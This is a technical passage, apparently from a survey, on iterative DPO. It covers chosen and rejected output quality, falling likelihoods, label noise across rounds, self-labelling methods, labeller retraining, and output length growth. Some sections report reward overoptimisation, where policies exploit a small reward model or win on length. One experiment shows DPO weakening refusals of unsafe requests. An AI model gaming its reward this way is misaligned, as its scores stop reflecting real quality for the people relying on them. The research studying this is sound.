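Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen outputs matters most. If the chosen outputs follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

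$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If beta is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, the reference distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the rejected-output distribution $\pi_l$ cancel, leaving the chosen-output distribution $\pi_w$. The model therefore learns to write no better than the chosen outputs it imitates.

At the more usual beta of 0.1, however, the power is 10, so a text that is 1.5 times as common among chosen outputs as among rejected ones has its probability multiplied by about 58 before renormalising. The model can therefore go well beyond the average chosen output, in whatever direction separates the two groups.

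*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports an extreme case in which DPO pushed a model far past the answers it was trained to prefer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81, until almost every word was a heading.

In ordinary use, better chosen outputs help. Pan and colleagues ranked five outputs per prompt with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. When the rejected output was always the worst, changing the chosen output from second worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen output was always the best, changing the rejected output from second best to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

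The first comparison also widens the gap, so it can't separate the two effects. In another test, when the researchers kept the chosen outputs identical and changed only the gap, the win rate moved by just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They also show that online DPO can reduce to SFT. In their set-up, the chosen outputs stay fixed and each rejected output is a random sample from the current model. For such samples, the average of the rejected term in the gradient is zero:

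$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

When beta is small, the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is close to $\beta/2$ for every pair, so the rejected outputs nearly cancel out. This leaves SFT on the chosen outputs, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference. The experimental results are fairly consistent with this. On UltraFeedback prompts, SFT on the chosen outputs reached 35.8% and online DPO reached 37.6%, both starting from 12.7%. On a smaller dataset, SFT reached 18.7% and online DPO reached 19.0%.

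This result doesn't apply directly to iterative DPO, which usually rejects the worst of several outputs instead of a random one, so the rejected term no longer averages to zero. The chosen outputs also come from the model itself, so they change from round to round.

Other experiments found that the contrast between chosen and rejected outputs was essential. In the control by Zhao and colleagues, SFT on the chosen outputs barely helped. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes preference pairs in which the chosen outputs came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. SFT on the chosen outputs lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the chosen outputs were weaker than the data the model had already seen.

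Pan and colleagues' results probably differ from Olmo 3's mostly because their models had different amounts to gain from imitating good outputs. Pan and colleagues' best outputs were much better than what their model could write, so imitating them worked. Olmo 3 had little left to gain from imitation, but could still learn from the difference between good and bad outputs. Iterative DPO is closer to the Olmo 3 case, because its chosen outputs are ones the model can already produce.

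The source of the rejected outputs can matter a good deal even when the chosen ones are excellent. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using correct programs from GPT-4o as the chosen outputs throughout. After training, 59.7% of the model's programs passed the tests when the rejected outputs were failed programs from its own original version, compared with 63.3% when they were failed programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

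The rejected samples still had to look like programs. When they were gibberish of the same length, DPO did about as well as SFT on the chosen programs alone for three of the four model sizes tested. The researchers think a model's own failures are often near misses to which it already assigns high probability, which leaves DPO little difference between chosen and rejected programs to learn from.

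A developer can raise the quality of the chosen outputs by sampling more outputs for each prompt. Xiao and colleagues found that taking both the best and the worst from a larger pool didn't reliably help and often made results worse. When they kept the worst of five as the rejected output and enlarged only the pool for the chosen one, the win rate rose, but only up to a point.

### When both outputs become less likely

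As Pang and colleagues' results showed, the chosen output can become less likely during DPO. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, explain why the rejected output can dominate. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two probabilities are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_l)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

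If the chosen output has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected output. If the rejected output falls to 0.001, it becomes 400 times as sensitive. Compare two ways in which training could change these probabilities, at a beta of 0.1:

| | Start | Chosen output rises | Both outputs fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen output | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
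| Rejected output | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| All other text | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.799 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.517 |

Most people would want the first change, but the second gives a lower loss, even though 80% of the time the model now writes something that nobody compared. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes the limiting case, where the rejected output's probability reaches zero. The DPO loss is then zero even if the chosen output has a probability of only 0.2 and a third text has 0.8.

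A DPO step can make the chosen output less likely because texts share parameters in a real network, so lowering the rejected output's score can also lower the score of a similar chosen output. The steep slope alone doesn't cause this. If every text had its own adjustable score, the step would raise the chosen output's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and the chosen output would become more likely.

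In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified network and find that the probability of the chosen output tends to fall more when the network represents the chosen and rejected outputs similarly. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own outputs. In more than 70% of the pairs, both outputs were refusals. The share of requests that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the refusal was always the preferred output when a pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer. When chosen and rejected outputs become more alike, training can therefore slow down and can also push the model away from the behaviour the outputs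 share.

When Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, the chosen and rejected outputs both became less likely, and the probability of the rejected outputs fell faster. Training for so many epochs on so little data exaggerates the effect but makes it easy to see.

A common remedy is the likelihood term on the chosen output that Pang and colleagues added, with a weight of $\alpha$:

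$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

In the example above, an $\alpha$ of 1 gives a total loss of 0.88 if the chosen output's probability rises and 2.13 if both probabilities fall, so training now favours the first change. With an $\alpha$ below about 0.10, training would still favour the second.

Giving the likelihood term too large a weight causes a different problem. DPO's push on the chosen output fades as the model learns the pair, while the likelihood term keeps its full weight. At a beta of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 1, the likelihood term is always at least ten times as strong as DPO's push. In Cho and colleagues' small run, it drove the chosen output's probability towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference model.

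An alternative, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture, typically half the current model's probability and half the reference model's. The mixture can't fall below half its original value however unlikely the rejected output becomes, so suppressing that output further barely reduces the loss. In the example, the loss would be 0.659 if the chosen output's probability rose and 0.694 if both outputs' probabilities fell.

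On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.7 with DPO, 73.5 with the likelihood term and 74.3 with bounded DPO. These differences could be due to chance, since the test has only 541 prompts and the researchers ran each version once. They didn't test repeated rounds.

Removing similar pairs may work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose outputs were least similar in the network's representations, and the model refused more unsafe requests than it did with the likelihood term. Counting how many characters or words differed did not identify the pairs that harmed training.

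Reusing old rejected outputs remedies convergence but carries a risk. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output does more damage to the probabilities of other text, and that on-policy rejected outputs reduce this damage. But Cai and colleagues got better results from less likely rejected outputs, even when all the candidates came from the same small model (63.1% against 61.9%). They ran only one stage of DPO, so damage could still build up over several rounds.

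### Finding the cause in a stalled run

A developer whose model has stopped improving can tell these causes apart by recording a few measurements each round and then changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | What to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs too alike | A fixed outside judge finds a shrinking gap, and the loss stays near 0.693 throughout the round | Take rejected outputs from an earlier model |
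| Chosen outputs too weak | The gap stays wide, but the chosen outputs stop improving from round to round | Keep the rejected outputs and substitute better chosen ones |
| Both outputs falling | The loss falls, but so does the probability of the chosen outputs | Add the likelihood term or remove the most similar pairs |

A fall in the chosen output's probability is not always harmful, because the lost probability may move to outputs that are just as good. Someone has to read the model's new outputs to check. More than one cause can also be present, since a pair of similar outputs both weakens the gradient and makes the chosen output's probability more likely to fall.

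Sometimes another part of the training set-up causes the problem. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. After the first DPO run, the model was less accurate than it had been after SFT. A mechanism that spreads work evenly among the experts had remained on during DPO, and the top-ranked expert had changed since SFT for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism off, it changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the answers without harming the model's reasoning.

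## What happens when the preference labels are wrong?

Random labelling errors do less harm over repeated rounds than recurring errors do, as theory predicts. Errors can also do more harm when the model in training labels its own outputs. Some errors are unavoidable because people disagree and judge models are biased.

Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. At the start of a round, every pair pushes the model with about the same strength, so each flipped pair cancels one correct pair. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped, the average push falls to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its full strength. The push is at 80% of full strength when 10% of the labels are flipped, 40% when 30% are flipped, and zero when half are flipped. When 70% are flipped, it is back at 40% but points the wrong way.

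### How a mistake outlasts its round

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt, one good and one bad, and at first gives each half the time. A wrong label in round one makes the bad answer 7.4 times as likely as the good one, so the model gives the bad answer 88% of the time.

Round two may not correct the mistake, even if the labeller is now right. The chance that four sampled outputs include both answers has fallen from 88% before the mistake to 40%, and without both answers there is no pair to learn the correction from.

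The choice of reference model also affects how far training on the correct label can undo the mistake. Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that this training stops when the margin between the implicit rewards reaches 0.2. If the reference is still the original model, the good answer ends up 7.4 times as likely as the bad one. If the reference is the round-one model, the same margin only makes the two answers equally likely again, because the penalty now discourages the model from moving away from what it learned from the wrong label.

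A model that labels its own outputs has a further problem, because the mistake can also change the next round's labels.

### Random flips over three rounds

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested how much label errors accumulate. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 examples from Anthropic's collection of helpful conversations, then ran three rounds of DPO on 12,000 training examples. After each round, the model wrote new outputs, UltraRM-13B (a reward model) labelled them, and the researchers flipped a set share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the trained models' outputs with the SFT model's. The last two columns show Fu and Xue's own method, which, from round two onwards, uses a different reference model.

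| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

The weaker training signal explains most of the pattern, although Fu and Xue conclude that noise builds up over the rounds. Without flipped labels, ordinary iterative DPO finished 13.9 points above 50%. If the gain were proportional to the average training signal, it would be 11.1 points with 10% of labels flipped and 5.6 with 30%. The actual gains were 9.7 and 3.2. Results at 50% and 70% were also slightly worse than this rough prediction. All four shortfalls were between 1.0 and 2.4 points, so any compounding was small, and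 with 1,000 test prompts each shortfall could be due to chance.

Flipping half the labels is a better test of pure noise than flipping 70% of them. In the 70% row, most labels were wrong, so a model that learned from them successfully would get worse every round. After three rounds with half the labels flipped, the model was about where it started.

The evidence of decline is stronger in round three with 10% of labels flipped. The win rate on the training domain fell by only 1.8 points, but on prompts from UltraFeedback, which the model had not trained on, it fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers fell from 28.7% to 23.4%. Fu and Xue report UltraFeedback results only for 10% flips, so these results don't show whether the flips caused the decline.

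They also report a "Gold Reward", but this comes from UltraRM-13B, the model that labelled the training pairs, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. It fell from 0.621 to 0.589 in round three. Fu and Xue describe the decline as over-optimisation, but over-optimisation would have raised the labeller's score. A fall in both measures fits a noisy or unstable training run better.

### A reference made from several models

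Fu and Xue's remedy is to replace the reference model with a weighted average of the SFT model and the model from each completed round:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t = 1$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for all the parameters of the model after round $t$. The method freezes these and learns only the weights $\alpha_t$, choosing them so that the averaged model gives chosen outputs a higher probability than rejected ones. A bonus for spreading the weights evenly stops one model from taking nearly all the weight. With 10% of the preference labels flipped, the win rate was 63.0% without the bonus, 68.4% at the best setting, and 64.8% when the bonus was too strong.

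A plain average of the models reached 63.7%, so the learned weights mattered. But the merged reference helped almost as much with no flipped labels (6.9 points in round three) as with 10% flipped (8.7 points), so it doesn't work mainly by filtering out wrong labels. More likely, the older models in the average keep the reference closer to the starting point. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in every round would have tested this, but Fu and Xue don't report such a run.

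They do include rDPO, which corrects the loss for a known flip rate. With $\mathcal{L}_{wl}$ for the loss on the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}_{lw}$ for the loss with the outputs swapped, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{wl} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{lw}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. Training with it reached 65.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, better than ordinary iterative DPO or the plain average. The correction requires knowing the flip rate and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. As the flip rate approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the correction magnifies the noise.

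### How random errors become systematic

With enough data, random errors average out. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random preference noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and performance still followed the same scaling trend, though slightly less closely. The paper's explanation is that noisy labels need more samples before the trend becomes clear.

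Real labellers make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Suppose two labellers are each right 90% of the time. The first makes mistakes at random, so on every kind of text the labels still push the model in the right direction, at an average of 80% of full strength. The second is always wrong about one kind of text, which makes up a tenth of the pairs, and always right about the rest. More labels from the second labeller only reinforce that mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise shows mathematically that wrong labels dominate the gradient on examples where errors are likely.

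Passing random errors through a preference model can turn them into systematic ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model standing in for people. For iterative DPO, they first fitted a preference model to the original pairs, then used it to label new outputs in all three rounds. They also ran ordinary DPO once, directly on the original pairs. These are win rates against the SFT model, so 50% means no change:

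| Labels flipped | DPO, one stage | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

About 30% of the labels in the first row already contradicted the large reward model's ranking, because Zhang and colleagues drew them from Bradley–Terry probabilities. Flipping 45% of the labels raises that share to 48%, barely better than the 50% that random labels would give.

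DPO on those labels hardly changed the model, as expected, but iterative DPO made it much worse. Independent coin tosses in each round would have left the model near 50%, as Fu and Xue found, so the preference model must have consistently favoured worse outputs. Random errors in its training labels had taught it mistaken preferences, which it then applied to every new output. Choosing the best and worst of eight outputs by its scores would then tend to select the pairs where its errors were most extreme.

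With 30% of the preference labels flipped, the later rounds still helped. The final model was about as good as one trained directly on the original pairs, but it took more computing to train.

Part of the damage may come from discarding the labeller's uncertainty. If a preference model gives one output a 55% chance of being better, iterative DPO normally treats that output as certainly better. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, trains on the original pairs and uses these probabilities as targets, optionally mixed with the recorded labels. With the probability $\hat p$ alone as the target, the gradient for a pair is proportional to $\hat p - \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards. For a 55% preference, the gradient is zero at a margin of 0.2.

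DP3O had a win rate of 54.2% when 45% of the preference labels were flipped, so a poor preference model doesn't necessarily ruin the result. But DP3O also avoids generating new outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the uncertainty.

### Separate preference models and implicit rewards

Zhang and colleagues found that a separate preference model was a better labeller than DPO's implicit reward, even though a model fitted to the same pairs can't contain information that the pairs lack.

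They ran three rounds twice, once with a separate preference model and once with labels from the implicit reward. The score here averages the win rate against the SFT model with the win rate against the dataset's preferred outputs:

| Method | Final score |
|---|---|
| DPO, one stage | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO, implicit reward | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO, separate preference model | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O, separate preference model's probabilities | 74.3% |

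New outputs with implicit labels added 3.5 points to one-stage DPO, and switching to the separate labeller added another 5.9. In this experiment, the source of the labels mattered more than the new outputs. Keeping the labeller's probabilities added 1.6 points, which is too small a gain to be sure of from one run.

A separate reward model may handle wrong labels better than DPO's implicit reward because it is less able to memorise them. It uses the same network as the language model, but replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single score. In Pythia 1.4B, the scoring layer has about 2,000 parameters and the layer it replaces has 103 million. The implicit reward also sums a term for every token in an output, which gives it many more ways to fit a particular pair.

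Zhang and colleagues tested this by assigning every training label at random. After three epochs, the implicit model's training loss was close to zero, although the random labels contained no pattern to learn, and its loss on the unaltered validation labels had risen. On both sets, the separate model's loss stayed at about the level of guessing.

This result is good evidence that DPO can fit wrong labels very closely, which matters for iterative training because a model that has memorised bad labels may apply them to its next outputs. It doesn't prove that a separate, explicit reward model can't memorise them too. The explicit model was trained at the same learning rate as the implicit one, and it might have fitted the random labels with more training or different settings.

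The implicit reward can be more accurate than a separate labeller, as it was in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A developer should check both on a few hundred new outputs before choosing one.

### Retraining the labeller

If a fixed labeller keeps making the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to correct the labeller each round. Wolf and colleagues studied this with RLHF, using a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided labels in place of people, and much smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, learned from those labels.

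In each of four rounds, the language model wrote pairs of outputs for 1,000 instructions, the large reward model labelled them, and a new small reward model was trained on the labels. The language model was then trained against the small model for 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four seeds, far more than usual in this field.

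The labels were correct by construction, since the large reward model defined what counted as good. The errors arose because the small reward model did not fully learn those preferences. In the first round, the small model's scores kept rising as the language model moved away from its starting point, but the large model's scores eventually collapsed below zero. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the two scores, but the improvement flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

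Training each small reward model on all the pairs collected so far worked best. Using only the latest pairs, or an equal-sized sample from every round, also improved on a single round, but by less. By round four the pooled set was four times as large as the others, so its advantage may come mostly from having more data. The old pairs don't need new labels, so a developer has little reason to discard them if the extra computing is acceptable.

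Wolf and colleagues also tried combining all the reward models trained so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods clearly beat using only the newest reward model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close to the results from pooling the data.

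Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the last round's model, it overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, and average true scores stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The better reward models in those rounds couldn't repair the language model, partly because its outputs had become too uniform. Starting from a blend of the last round's model and the model that round had started from gave steady average gains, but the worst runs still did not recover.

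When training restarts from the SFT model, the model has to relearn everything in each round. Wolf and colleagues think the blend might overtake restarting after more rounds, especially with larger reward models, but four rounds were too few to test this.

These experiments used PPO, which scores new outputs throughout training and can keep finding ones that the reward model overrates for thousands of steps. They also used a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each round of DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it has less opportunity to exploit the labeller's errors. The number of useful rounds and the size of the collapse therefore don't carry over directly to DPO.

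The advice about data and starting points is easier to apply to DPO. Old pairs still record correct preferences about outputs the model might produce again. Restarting from SFT removes mistakes the last model learned, as long as the retraining pairs no longer contain them. But the main benefit depends on new labels from a reliable source, which iterative DPO with a frozen reward model doesn't get.

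### When a model checks its own labels

When a model labels its own outputs, nothing outside the model corrects its errors. If the implicit reward ranks the outputs, DPO strengthens preferences the model already has, including the wrong ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) prove in *CREAM* that this loop converges under certain assumptions, but the proof concerns the training loss and does not show that the labels or outputs improve.

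Their method uses disagreement between successive models as a warning that a label may be unreliable. In each round it works as follows:

1. The current model writes five outputs per prompt.
2. The current and previous models each rank them by implicit reward.
3. The method measures how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order. The average share over all prompts is the consistency rate, $C$.
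4. Training uses the current model's best and worst outputs, with a weight of $C$ on the normal DPO loss and $1-C$ on the loss with the labels swapped.

The combined loss for a pair is smallest when $\sigma(m) = C$. The target margin is therefore 2.4 at a consistency of 0.92, and zero, meaning no preference, at 0.5. Because $C$ is one average for the whole round, CREAM softens every label equally and does not remove individual doubtful pairs.

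Wang, He and colleagues compared this with ordinary self-labelling over five rounds of DPO on Llama 3. The scores are average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions.

| Method | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-labelling | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

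The ordinary method gained less than a point in round one and then lost more than 12 points, which is one of the clearest published cases of repeated rounds doing serious harm. CREAM also stopped improving after round three, but its performance did not collapse.

A weaker training signal doesn't explain all of CREAM's benefit. In round two, CREAM scored 83.4%, while reducing the ordinary DPO loss to a quarter of its size gave 81.3%, as did replacing the measured consistency with a hand-tuned constant. These tests covered question answering, so they don't show whether CREAM would prevent a similar decline in open-ended writing.

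The paper's average consistency of only 0.39 for the first DPO round is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Below 0.5, the swapped labels carry more weight than the original ones, so training would favour the output that the model had ranked worst, yet accuracy rose. Another table gives 0.73 for the agreement between CREAM's first two models, so it is unclear which value applies. Consistency in later rounds was between 0.81 and 0.92, which softens the labels only moderately.

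Checking labels for agreement also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. With the weaker Llama 2, ordinary self-labelling cut average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM ended at 50.5%. Labels from an outside reward model, improved with the known answers to the questions, raised accuracy to 59.4%. Consistency checks therefore prevented the decline caused by the weak model's own labels, but most of the available improvement required outside information.

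Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare two judgements from the same model rather than from successive models. One comes from prompting the model to act as a judge, and the other from its implicit reward. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on about half of the pairs, as they would if either were guessing. On the RewardBench benchmark, the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time.

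Keeping only the pairs on which both judges agree can help if their errors are independent. If one judge is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, they agree on 54% of pairs, and 78% of those labels are correct. If the second judge is only guessing, this filter discards half the pairs and accuracy stays at 70%. If both judges make the same mistakes, their agreement makes wrong labels look more trustworthy than they are.

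Zhou and colleagues' method, SCIR, trains on the agreed pairs and also trains the two judges to agree with each other. They compared it with three other sources of labels, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Labels from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as a prompted judge | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| The implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
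| A separate reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

The prompted judge's early gain disappeared, while the implicit reward and the separate reward model continued to help. SCIR did much better than either, but besides filtering pairs, it updates the labels at every training step, averages four judging prompts and penalises long outputs. When the researchers repeated round three without selecting agreed pairs, the result was still 22.4%, and without training the judges to agree, 22.7%. Each of these two steps seems to help a little, but neither explains the whole lead over the separate reward model.

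Training judges to agree could also make their agreement less informative, because they might learn to share mistakes. The evidence so far is encouraging. For a stronger version of Mistral, the labels the judges agreed on became more accurate on RewardBench over SCIR's rounds, but less accurate under ordinary self-rewarding. *ConsistRM* (2026) applies a related idea to judge models, rewarding consistent verdicts and critiques without human labels, and reports better results than the alternatives it tested. Neither experiment rules out a bias that every internal judge shares.

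### When fresh labels correct earlier errors

New labels can correct an earlier mistake if the model still produces both the bad output and a better one, and the labeller can tell them apart. One round of correct labels can then cancel an equally strong round of wrong ones. If 30% of the new labels are flipped at random, cancelling the mistake would take about two and a half rounds. If the labeller makes the same mistake every time, the new labels will reinforce it.

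A developer can look for recurring errors by having independent people check a sample of labels from each round. Suppose they check 300 pairs and find 30 wrong labels, so the labeller is 90% accurate overall. But if 20 of those errors come from the 30 pairs that differ in a drug dose, two thirds of the dose labels are wrong, and further rounds will make the model worse at doses while it improves elsewhere.

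When a labeller misjudges a certain kind of text, using it to label more outputs won't help. The developer needs to correct the labels on the affected pairs, retrain the labeller or replace it for that kind of text, and remove the old errors from any pooled data. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest then restarting from the SFT model, because a badly damaged model may not recover even with better labels.

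## How do length, variety and tone change over the rounds?

A preference pair records only which output was better overall, so DPO also changes features of the text that nobody meant to change. Over repeated rounds, outputs often get longer and less varied, and a slight tone can become strong. The size of these changes depends largely on how developers build the pairs.

### Why outputs get longer

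Shen and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's answers grew longer as soon as it trained on its own outputs. After one stage of DPO on other models' outputs, its answers averaged 1,623 characters. When the pairs included its own outputs and the labeller stayed the same, they averaged 2,198. Further rounds made the growth worse, and very long answers could stop the model improving. Stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

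A labeller that favours long outputs would be enough to make outputs grow, because it would pick the longer ones in every round. Shen and colleagues also suspect the DPO loss. When one model writes both outputs for a prompt, the chosen and rejected outputs have an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs from other models. Similar outputs are hard for a reward model to rank. They also think that forcing two similar, probable texts apart makes the gradient too large and degrades the writing. The claim about the gradient is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues' analysis implies that similar outputs give a smaller gradient. A large gradient also wouldn't explain why a degraded model would write too much instead of too little.

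Their remedy depends on whether the reference model agrees with the reward model. They measure agreement by how much more probable the reference model makes the chosen output than the rejected one:

$$s_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

With $s_\pi$ for the same quantity in the model being trained, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\pi - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]\big)$$

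Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary DPO, in which every pair starts the round at 50% of the maximum push. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and beta is 0.1, a pair with an $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of 30 starts at 82%, and one with an $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of −30 starts at 18%.

Agreement between the reward model and the reference model is related to length because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. When the reward model scores the longer of two outputs higher, that output is often less probable under the reference model, so the pair counts for less. The extra term therefore discourages longer outputs without counting tokens.

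It may reduce variety, though. The exact solution for this loss is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha}\,\exp\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)$$

so each round raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, as the self-rewarding loop analysed by Fu and colleagues does. If the reference moves every round, this sharpening compounds. Shen and colleagues compared methods by win rate and length, which would not reveal a loss of variety.

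The remedy worked on those measures. When it was combined with a likelihood term on the chosen output, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers of 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method, reached 38.8% with slightly longer answers. SimPO produced much longer answers than the other methods when repeated, although it averages log-probability over tokens partly to discourage long outputs.

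### Charging for every token

A more direct approach is to put length into the loss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards and $|y|$ is an output's length in tokens. The plus sign looks like a reward for length but has the opposite effect. If the chosen output is longer, the loss starts lower and the pair pushes the model less. At their $\alpha$ of 0.02, a pair whose chosen output is 50 tokens longer starts at 27% of the maximum push, and one whose chosen output is 50 tokens shorter starts at 73%. If the chosen output is 200 tokens longer, the pair has almost no effect.

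In the exact solution, this is the same as subtracting $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. With $\alpha = 0.02$, an output 100 tokens longer than another loses 2 more units of reward. Under Bradley–Terry, people would have to prefer the longer output 88% of the time to offset this penalty.

Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model OpenChat 3.5 for three rounds. The first round used existing answers and no length penalty, because the model's answers were still shorter than those of the leading models. The other two rounds used new outputs labelled by a reward model and applied the penalty. GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

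| Stage | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, no penalty in any round | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to about four times their original length. For example, one answer to why the moon is visible during the day was a long numbered list that falsely claimed the moon is always in the sky during the day.

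Much of the gain on AlpacaEval remains after controlling for length. Without a length penalty in training, the raw win rate rose by 45 points and the length-controlled win rate by 28. The model trained with the penalty had an even higher length-controlled win rate, and its answers stayed about as long as GPT-4's.

The results on other tests are less encouraging. On Arena-Hard, one stage of DPO raised the win rate from 13.0% to 22.1%. Three rounds reached only 18.1% without the penalty and 20.7% with it, so the extra rounds did not help on these harder prompts. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 65.8% over the two penalised rounds. Liu and colleagues describe the final model as on a par with GPT-4 based on AlpacaEval, but a model that matched GPT-4 would win far more than a fifth of the comparisons on Arena-Hard, where the opponent is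 an older GPT-4.

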